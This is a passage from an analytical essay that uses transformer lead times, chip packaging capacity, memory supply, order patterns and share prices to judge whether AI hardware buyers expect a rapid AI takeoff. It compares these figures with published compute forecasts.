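NIAC argued that custom transformer specifications complicate production and reduce factory capacity, and that neither utilities nor manufacturers had enough incentive to agree on standard models.

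POWER replied that utilities have legitimate reasons to be careful, including testing, cybersecurity and rules on domestic content. Tarver also adds 12 to 15% to the factory price and so has an interest in persuading utilities to try other suppliers. The promised 12 to 14 months exclude the time to prepare and approve the drawings.

Tarver is probably right that some buyers could get transformers sooner, since Fayyaz found spare factory capacity and much shorter waits in Asia. The shortage is of transformers that US utilities are willing and allowed to buy. A data centre developer with plenty of money and fewer procurement rules may therefore wait much less than average, at least for equipment on its own side of the grid connection.

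### What the waits reveal about AI

Transformer lead times help estimate when data centres can open. A power transformer ordered in December 2026 with an average wait of 128 weeks would arrive around the end of May 2029. A developer that plans to open a campus before then and has no transformer on order will have to find a faster supplier, buy another customer's slot or refurbish an old unit.

Transformer lead times are much weaker evidence of what AI companies expect, partly because transformers are so cheap compared with chips. In Wood Mackenzie's example, a 20-megavolt-ampere step-up unit costs $1.28 million. At that rate, enough transformer capacity for a one-gigawatt campus would cost about $64 million, less than 0.2% of the $40 billion Nvidia expects to earn from a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. A developer could sensibly order the transformers for a project it thought would probably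 fail.

Many proposed data centres will fail or open late. Wood Mackenzie expects US data centre capacity to reach about 110 gigawatts by 2030, but developers were still looking for power for roughly 600 gigawatts of proposed projects, according to the American Public Power Association. If they reserved transformers for even a tenth of that capacity, they could raise the apparent need by more than half.

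Three-phase pad-mounted transformers are the best class to watch for AI demand. Their average wait rose from 30 to 46 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, while waits for power and step-up transformers fell. Foley & Lardner reported that one contractor's range for 2026 was 40 to 65 weeks, which suggests that the wait had not eased. But a buyer who needs a pad-mounted transformer in 2029 can order it as late as 2028.

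## From orders to the computing power buyers expect

Orders for AI hardware are measured in wafers, memory, gigawatts and dollars, while forecasts of AI progress usually use computing power. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's main accelerator in 2023. Converting orders into H100-equivalents requires several rough assumptions. Working out what buyers expect requires more assumptions, because a sensible buyer orders more than it expects to need, and suppliers deliver less than customers want during a shortage.

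### From packaging wafers to gigawatts

Starting from TSMC's packaging capacity, the conversion for 2027 is

accelerators = wafers a month × 12 × share used for accelerators × working accelerators per wafer

gigawatts = accelerators × kilowatts per accelerator / 1,000,000

**Capacity.** The high case uses the reported figures of 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 200,000 a year later, which average 165,000. The low case starts from 110,000, the top of the range in *Methodology* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. With the same 54% growth, it averages about 140,000. The reported figures look more accurate so far. Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise* cites a UBS estimate that Nvidia would want 678,000 wafers in 2026. If Nvidia keeps the 59% share that Epoch AI estimates for 2025, total demand would be about 96,000 wafers a month,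 close to the 2026 average of 100,000 from the reported figures.

**Share used for accelerators.** Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 87% of CoWoS capacity in 2025. Smaller designers used some of the rest, and some was probably idle. The cases put the accelerator share at 85% and 95%.

**Accelerators per wafer.** Epoch AI estimates how many packages fit on a wafer from the total area of the dies and memory stacks in each package. Two dies at the reticle limit and eight stacks cover about 2,700 square millimetres, so roughly 16 packages fit, and about 15 of them work if the yield is 95%. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 wafers in 2025, or about 94,000 a quarter. Epoch AI's sales data show that Nvidia sold about 1.03 million accelerators in the third quarter, which is only about 11 per wafer. Part of the gap is stock that Nvidia had made but not sold,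 including roughly 700,000 H200s.

Nvidia expects its 4.25-gigawatt Ohio site to hold about 1.5 million GPUs, or about 2.8 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and all other uses. A Blackwell Ultra chip alone draws up to 1.4 kilowatts, so 2 kilowatts is a reasonable low estimate of total power per accelerator.

| Assumption or result for 2027 | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average capacity, wafers a month | 140,000 | 165,000 |
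| Share used for accelerators | 85% | 95% |
| Working accelerators per wafer | 11 | 15 |
| Kilowatts per accelerator | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| **Accelerators** | **16 million** | **28 million** |
| **New power demand** | **31 gigawatts** | **79 gigawatts** |

The range is wide because each case shifts every assumption in the same direction. Nvidia's own forecast provides a check that doesn't depend on wafers. Its data centre revenue should be about $390 billion in fiscal 2027, and 75% growth would raise that to roughly $690 billion. At $40 billion a gigawatt, that is about 17 gigawatts. Epoch AI attributes a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia, so the total for all designers would be just under 30 gigawatts, close to the low case.

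This check also shows that revenue growth is a poor measure of growth in power. Most of Nvidia's 2026 sales were Blackwell systems at $25 billion a gigawatt, so it probably sold about 15 gigawatts. Its revenue could therefore grow by 75% while the gigawatts it sells grow by only 15 to 20%. Packaging capacity is growing much faster than that, so either TSMC will have some to spare in 2027, or many customers buy less than the full set of Nvidia equipment that the $40 billion figure assumes. In the second case, Nvidia will sell more gigawatts.

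### The scarcest part sets the limit

Packaging was no longer the tightest part of the supply chain by the end of 2025. The four large designers used 98 to 99% of CoWoS capacity in the winter of 2024–25, but only 84% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their share of HBM rose from roughly two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, and once memory is the limit, adding packaging tools does not increase the number of accelerators produced.

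A Blackwell Ultra carries 288 gigabytes of HBM. If accelerators in 2027 carry the same amount, the low case needs about 4.5 billion gigabytes and the high case 8.1 billion. Micron valued the 2025 HBM market at $35 billion, which at about $13 a gigabyte is 2.7 billion gigabytes. HBM output would have to grow by about 30% a year to supply the low case and almost 75% for the high case. SK hynix expects the whole DRAM industry to ship only about 25% more in 2027. HBM can grow faster than DRAM as a whole, but two years of 75% growth looks unlikely.

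Processor wafers are less of an obstacle. About 60 of the largest possible dies fit on a wafer, and if 65% work, one wafer supplies about 20 two-die accelerators. The high case would need 1.4 million N3 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that world output had reached 445,000 N3 wafers a quarter by the end of 2025. If AI chips take 86% of N3 output in 2027, as Chiam and colleagues project, there would be just enough wafers even if output didn't grow.

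Limited power supply rules out the high case of 79 gigawatts. Epoch AI, which tracks the largest AI sites, expects Colossus 2 in Memphis to reach about 1.5 gigawatts in February 2027. The low case would fill 20 sites of that size in a year, and the high case more than 50. GE Vernova ships about 20 gigawatts of turbines a year to all its customers worldwide. The grid can supply some sites without new turbines, but far less than 79 gigawatts in one year. A reasonable estimate for 2027 is 30 to 40 gigawatts.

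### Growth in computing power

Growth rates are more reliable than levels here, because an error in the number of accelerators per wafer cancels out if it is the same in both years:

growth in computing power sold = growth in wafers × gain in computing power per wafer

Growth in 2025 gives an estimate of the second term. New computing power installed that year was 2.7 times the 2024 figure, according to Epoch AI. Average packaging capacity was about 2.1 times as high, so each wafer carried about 1.3 times as much computing power. The gain could be larger in 2027. According to Nvidia's published specifications, Rubin is roughly three times as fast as Blackwell Ultra in 8-bit arithmetic, the measure Epoch AI uses. But other designers' chips will probably improve less, and Nvidia will still sell some Blackwells, so the high case assumes that computing power per wafer doubles.

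| Period | Growth in capacity | Computing power, 1.3-fold gain | Computing power, twofold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2026 to 2027 | 54% | 2.0 times | 3.1 times |
| 2027 to 2028 | 30% | 1.7 times | 2.6 times |

Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. To keep up that pace, each wafer would have to carry 2.1 times as much computing power in 2027 as in 2026, and 2.5 times as much in 2028 as in 2027. The packaging figures therefore suggest that growth will still be very fast, but probably slower than in the past few years.

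On its August call, Nvidia claimed that Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the previous generation. That marketing figure describes how fast the system runs models, presumably under favourable conditions, so it doesn't belong in a comparison based on raw arithmetic performance. Still, the amount of useful AI work can grow faster than the number of H100-equivalents.

#### Comparison with takeoff scenarios

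AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* is the best-known attempt to estimate the hardware available in a takeoff. It supplements a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. It projects that the world's AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. The projection combines annual growth of 1.65-fold in chip production and 1.35-fold in performance per chip.

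The packaging figures give almost the same result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 10 million of them sold that year. With average packaging capacity and computing power per wafer growing 1.3-fold a year, suppliers would add about 24 million in 2026 and 52 million in 2027, for a total of 91 million. If computing power per wafer instead doubles in 2027, the total is 119 million.

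So the hardware orders match a takeoff scenario, but they provide hardly any evidence for one. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, from a later scenario project, points out that the AI 2027 compute forecast does not presuppose the scenario's other predictions. That forecast mostly extends trends in chip production, and the same hardware would also exist if AI sold well and research sped up only gradually. A takeoff driven by better software alone would not show up in orders.

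Forecasts for the end of the decade are easier to tell apart. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, expected 435 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. Europe 2031 projects that growth will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on the machines that print circuits, with capacity reaching about 370 gigawatts by then. Extending the low case gives about 110 gigawatts at the end of 2028. Reaching 435 gigawatts by the end of 2030 would then require adding more than 160 a year, compared with almost 90 a year to reach 370 by the end of 2031.

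The turbine queue does not support the larger forecast. GE Vernova's queue of 122 gigawatts covers every kind of customer and extends to about 2031, and AI probably accounts for less than half of it. Other turbine makers, solar power and the existing grid will supply a lot more, but a buyer who expected to add 160 gigawatts a year from 2029 would need to have already ordered much of the equipment with long lead times.

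### Working back from an order to a forecast

Even an honest buyer with no rationing game to play will usually order more than its best guess. The standard result is called the newsvendor rule, after a seller who has to buy newspapers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. Let Cu be the cost of being one unit short and Co the cost of having one unit too many. An extra unit saves Cu if demand turns out to be higher than the order and wastes Co if it doesn't. The seller should keep adding units until the two expected amounts are equal, which happens when

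probability that demand is no higher than the order = Cu / (Cu + Co)

Take a cloud company that loses four times as much from a missing accelerator as from a surplus one. The ratio is 4/5, so it should order enough to meet demand in 80% of cases. If its forecast is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of 100 and a sigma of 0.5, the best order is

100 × e^(0.5 × 0.84) = 152

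The company orders 152 units even though it thinks there is an 80% chance that it will need fewer. A reader who took the order as a forecast would overestimate the company's median estimate of its need by 50%.

Four to one is a plausible ratio for Nvidia. With a gross margin of about 75%, it loses $75 of profit on a missed $100 sale and at most $25 on the same amount of goods it can't sell, a ratio of 3 to 1. If it could recover half the cost of surplus goods, the ratio would be 6 to 1. However, the rule applies only to a buyer's last chance to order. In July Nvidia had committed to a little over 40% of the goods it would need in fiscal 2028 because it could still order the rest later. Turbine buyers' last chance comes years before delivery, when sigma is large, so the gap between order and forecast should be widest for them.

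The rule also makes it hard to infer a cause from the size of an order. Each row below changes one thing in the example above, and every change has the same result.

| What changes | From | To | Best order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | | | 152 |
| Ordinary growth raises the median forecast | 100 | 125 | 190 |
| Fear of rivals raises the cost of a shortfall | 4 | 9 | 190 |
| Cheap finance lowers the buyer's cost of a surplus | 1 | 0.44 | 190 |
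| The buyer sees a chance of a takeoff in which it would need ten times as much | None | One in nine | 190 |

The last row is the most relevant to what insiders expect. A 5% chance of needing 1,000 units raises the best order only from 152 to 165, and a 15% chance raises it to 219. But once the chance passes 20%, the best order jumps to about 1,000, because the chance that the last units pay off then exceeds the break-even of one in five. Real buyers would not be sure how many units a takeoff would require, so the jump would be less sudden, but orders should still respond weakly to a small chance of takeoff and strongly to a large one.

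Nothing in the order books resembles the strong response. Suppliers could not deliver ten times as much, but buyers don't seem to be asking for it either. SK hynix's customers request only a little more than twice the HBM it can supply, even though requests are free. Most large buyers therefore probably doubt they will need ten times their usual amount before about 2030.

A serious weakness of this inference is that the formula treats every surplus unit as equally costly, when a tenfold order that went wrong would bankrupt almost any buyer. A company could put the chance of a takeoff at 40% and still refuse to take that risk. The absence of enormous orders is therefore much better evidence of what buyers expect when ordering takes only a free request or a small deposit than when it takes a binding contract.

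### Demand that sales figures miss

Limited supply creates the opposite bias. A supplier sells the smaller of what customers want and what it can make. If Nvidia can make 170 units, its sales are 170 whether customers want 180 or 1,000. Statisticians call such data censored, and analysis of the sales figures alone cannot recover the unmet demand.

Nvidia's August forecast was for 70% growth, while its customers' forecasts implied 100%. The gap gives some idea of how much demand Nvidia can't supply. Huang told analysts that growth would be "a lot higher" without the supply limit, and Nvidia expects shortages to last at least until the end of fiscal 2028. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026) reported in December that Kress still saw demand above supply, even after Nvidia had raised its forecast.

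The two biases may roughly cancel. If Nvidia's sales this year are set at 100, its customers' forecasts for next year are 200, and as of August it could supply 170. Suppose customers forecast at the 80th percentile of their possible need, as a newsvendor would order, and sigma is 0.25 for a year ahead. Their median need would then be about 162 (200 / 1.23), slightly less than Nvidia could make. With a sigma of 0.15, it would be 176, and there would be a small shortage. Customers also pay nothing to make a forecast, so they may have exaggerated by more than this.

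Other evidence suggests that at least some of the hidden demand is real. Accelerator designers have accepted less memory per chip, and other buyers took the server DRAM that Chinese cloud companies gave up. NVIDIA reported that cloud companies were fully using its hardware. But all of this is as consistent with a shortfall of 10% as with one of 50%.

### Four readings of the same orders

If size can't separate the possible causes, the pattern of orders might. The table sets out what each reading predicts.

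| Reading | How far ahead buyers order | Contract length | Who leads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected takeoff | Well beyond what current sales justify, with a rush for early delivery | As long as possible at today's prices | AI labs, and companies that know their plans |
| Ordinary sales growth | About as far as lead times require | Similar to the contracts buyers have with their own customers | Clouds with paying customers |
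| Fear of falling behind rivals | One chip generation, with everyone moving at once | Short for chips, so that buyers can switch to the next one | Direct competitors |
| Cheap finance | As far as investors will fund | As long as lenders require | Neoclouds and startups with weak credit |

#### Order horizon

Buyers mostly order about as far ahead as they have to. TSMC orders tools about a year ahead, and buyers order heavy turbines five or six years ahead, both close to the lead times. As of April, no hyperscaler had signed a five-year turbine agreement, and Nvidia's July commitments were flat between fiscal 2028 and 2029. This fits buyers expecting ordinary growth better than buyers expecting a takeoff.

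The jump in orders for aeroderivative turbines is the main evidence on the other side. Those buyers are paying extra to have power a few years sooner, which a company would do if it expected a takeoff around 2028, but also if it was afraid of losing customers to a rival.

#### Contract length

Contracts are much longer for sites than for chips. Amazon's plan for two million more Nvidia GPUs covers about two years, and Huang described customers racing to reach each new generation. Short commitments on chips and a rush for the newest ones are what one would expect from rivalry. OpenAI's Ohio lease runs for 20 years. Nvidia said on the same call that lenders typically won't finance a site until one tenant guarantees its income for a long period. The lease's length may therefore reflect lenders' requirements more than OpenAI's expectations for the 2040s.

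Memory contracts of five years or more look at first like evidence of an expected takeoff, but phone and car makers want them too.

#### Type of buyer

The range of buyers is the best evidence for ordinary sales growth. Hyperscalers accounted for 56% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the October quarter. The rest, which includes sales to banks, car makers and national AI projects, was growing by about 100% a year, according to Huang. Nvidia's revenue from national projects more than tripled in a year. These customers have no access to unreleased models, so inside knowledge of a coming takeoff can't explain their orders.

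Demand depends more on outside finance than one would guess from the hyperscalers' share. Nvidia expects roughly a quarter of its business next year to come from AI labs that need its financial support. It also told analysts that venture investors put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025. By its estimate, about 70% of such money goes on computing. That would be about $280 billion, much more than Nvidia's data centre revenue over roughly the same six months. Some of this money will pay for computing in later years, and some of it came from Nvidia, but a large part of the demand clearly depends on investors' willingness to keep funding losses.

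Ordinary sales growth probably explains most of the orders, with rivalry making buyers order earlier and cheap finance adding perhaps a quarter. None of these patterns requires buyers to expect a takeoff. Many buyers could still see a modest chance of one, because the newsvendor example shows that such a belief would change their orders little.

### Whose beliefs the orders reveal

The people most likely to see a takeoff coming work at AI labs, but the labs place few hardware orders themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that cloud partners own virtually all of the computing power OpenAI and Anthropic use, and that OpenAI mostly rents its share on long-term contracts. Cloud companies therefore usually order the accelerators that OpenAI will use, and such an order shows that the cloud company expects OpenAI to pay.

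The amount of computing power a lab agrees to rent indicates how much it expects to need. Nvidia put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems through 2030. At $60 billion a gigawatt, Huang's figure for a complete data centre, that would cost about $720 billion. This is a very large bet for one company, but the "planned" commitments may not be binding. Nvidia will also support the credit of another, unnamed lab for nearly 2 gigawatts.

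Lenders limit how much computing power a lab can order, whatever it expects to need. If OpenAI's leaders became certain tomorrow that they would need 100 gigawatts in 2029, they could not sign for it, because nobody would finance it without sharing their confidence. So a lab's orders are evidence of its expectations only up to the amount its backers will finance.

A lab's computing power can also grow without any rise in total orders. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A lab that expects a takeoff might outbid other users for existing capacity, so the labs' share of the world's computing power may be a better early signal than total orders.

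| Company | Best evidence of its belief | What it knows | Main distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI labs | Long rental contracts | Unreleased models and research plans | Lenders limit what they can sign |
| Hyperscalers | Capital spending and purchase obligations | Their own customers; some lab plans | Fear of losing to rivals |
| Nvidia and other chip firms | Supply commitments | Many customers' forecasts | Customers exaggerate |
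| Memory, packaging and power suppliers | New factories | Chip firms' and developers' orders | They rely on forecasts made further up the chain |

Hyperscalers are probably the most informative group. They can pay for what they want, they lose money if they are wrong, and several work closely with labs and see their demand first-hand. On Nvidia's August call, Kress put the capital spending of the top five at nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, a rise of just over 60%. Much of the increase will go toward more expensive memory. A 60% rise is large but not extraordinary after the growth of the past few years.

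Component makers know much less about AI and mostly rely on the forecasts of Nvidia and other chip firms.

### The labs' dates and the delivery dates

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic had told the US government in March 2025 that it expected very powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. If the companies believed these dates, some of their largest data centers should open around then.

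| Date | Stated expectation | Hardware due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2026 to early 2027 | Anthropic: very powerful AI systems | Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, passes 1 gigawatt in October 2026; Colossus 2, which it shares, reaches 1.5 gigawatts in February 2027 |
| Early 2028 | OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | Meta's Hyperion site reaches 1.7 gigawatts in January; the first of nine phases at OpenAI's Ohio site could begin in February at the earliest |
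| 2029 to 2030 | | Most of OpenAI's 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, if growth continues; a power transformer ordered in December 2026 arrives in May 2029 |

The site sizes and dates for New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Hyperion are Epoch AI's estimates. Anthropic's sites fit its timeline reasonably well. Much of OpenAI's largest expansion seems to come after March 2028. This may be because OpenAI expects to need far more computing power once it has automated researchers, since it could run many copies of them. Or it may expect more customers using agents, which Huang estimated take 15 to 100 times as much computing power as a person using a model directly.

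The dates show which orders are too late to help, though they don't settle the matter. A heavy-duty turbine or large transformer ordered in December 2026 won't arrive in time to help meet a goal in March 2028. Any rush to meet that goal would have to show up in orders for equipment that arrives quickly, mainly accelerators, aeroderivative turbines and engines.

### Rising orders and falling shares

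Nvidia's supply commitments rose by $111 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. By the end of October, shares in SK hynix and Samsung were already far below their highs for the year. On 17 November, the day Nvidia raised its sales forecast, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* that the company's shares had fallen by more than 36% in a month.

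Huang's resignation on 12 November explains some of Nvidia's fall, so its share price is a poor measure of what investors thought about AI demand. The Korean shares are a better measure because they had fallen before he resigned.

Orders and share prices can move in different directions without investors being irrational, because share prices also depend on earnings beyond the period that orders cover. Investors may accept what order books imply about 2027 and still expect a slump in 2030. Suppose a company earns $10 a share every year and investors value it at $100 a share, using a discount rate of 10%. If they decide that its earnings will halve after three years, the value falls by 38%, to about $62, even though expected earnings and orders for the next three years haven't changed.

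That is weak evidence that most investors do not expect a takeoff to make chip companies much richer. They may still expect a takeoff, since competition or custom chips could cut Nvidia's margins even while demand for computing power soared. Investors also know less than the companies do. Nvidia says its board approved another $150 billion of share buybacks in September, so the board presumably thought the shares were good value shortly before they fell.

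The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have argued that long-term real interest rates would rise if people expected AI to transform the economy soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and companies would borrow heavily to invest. People who expect a catastrophe also have little reason to save. On this view, interest rates are a broader test of expectations than order books, because they reflect the beliefs of everyone with savings rather than those of a few dozen companies.

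Nvidia's partners plan to raise more than $500 billion from long-term investors to finance AI data centres, at what Kress called "relatively attractive rates". A lab that expected a takeoff would gladly borrow for decades at such rates, but an investor who expected one would ask for a much higher return. If the money arrives on those terms, the lenders probably expect something closer to ordinary growth.
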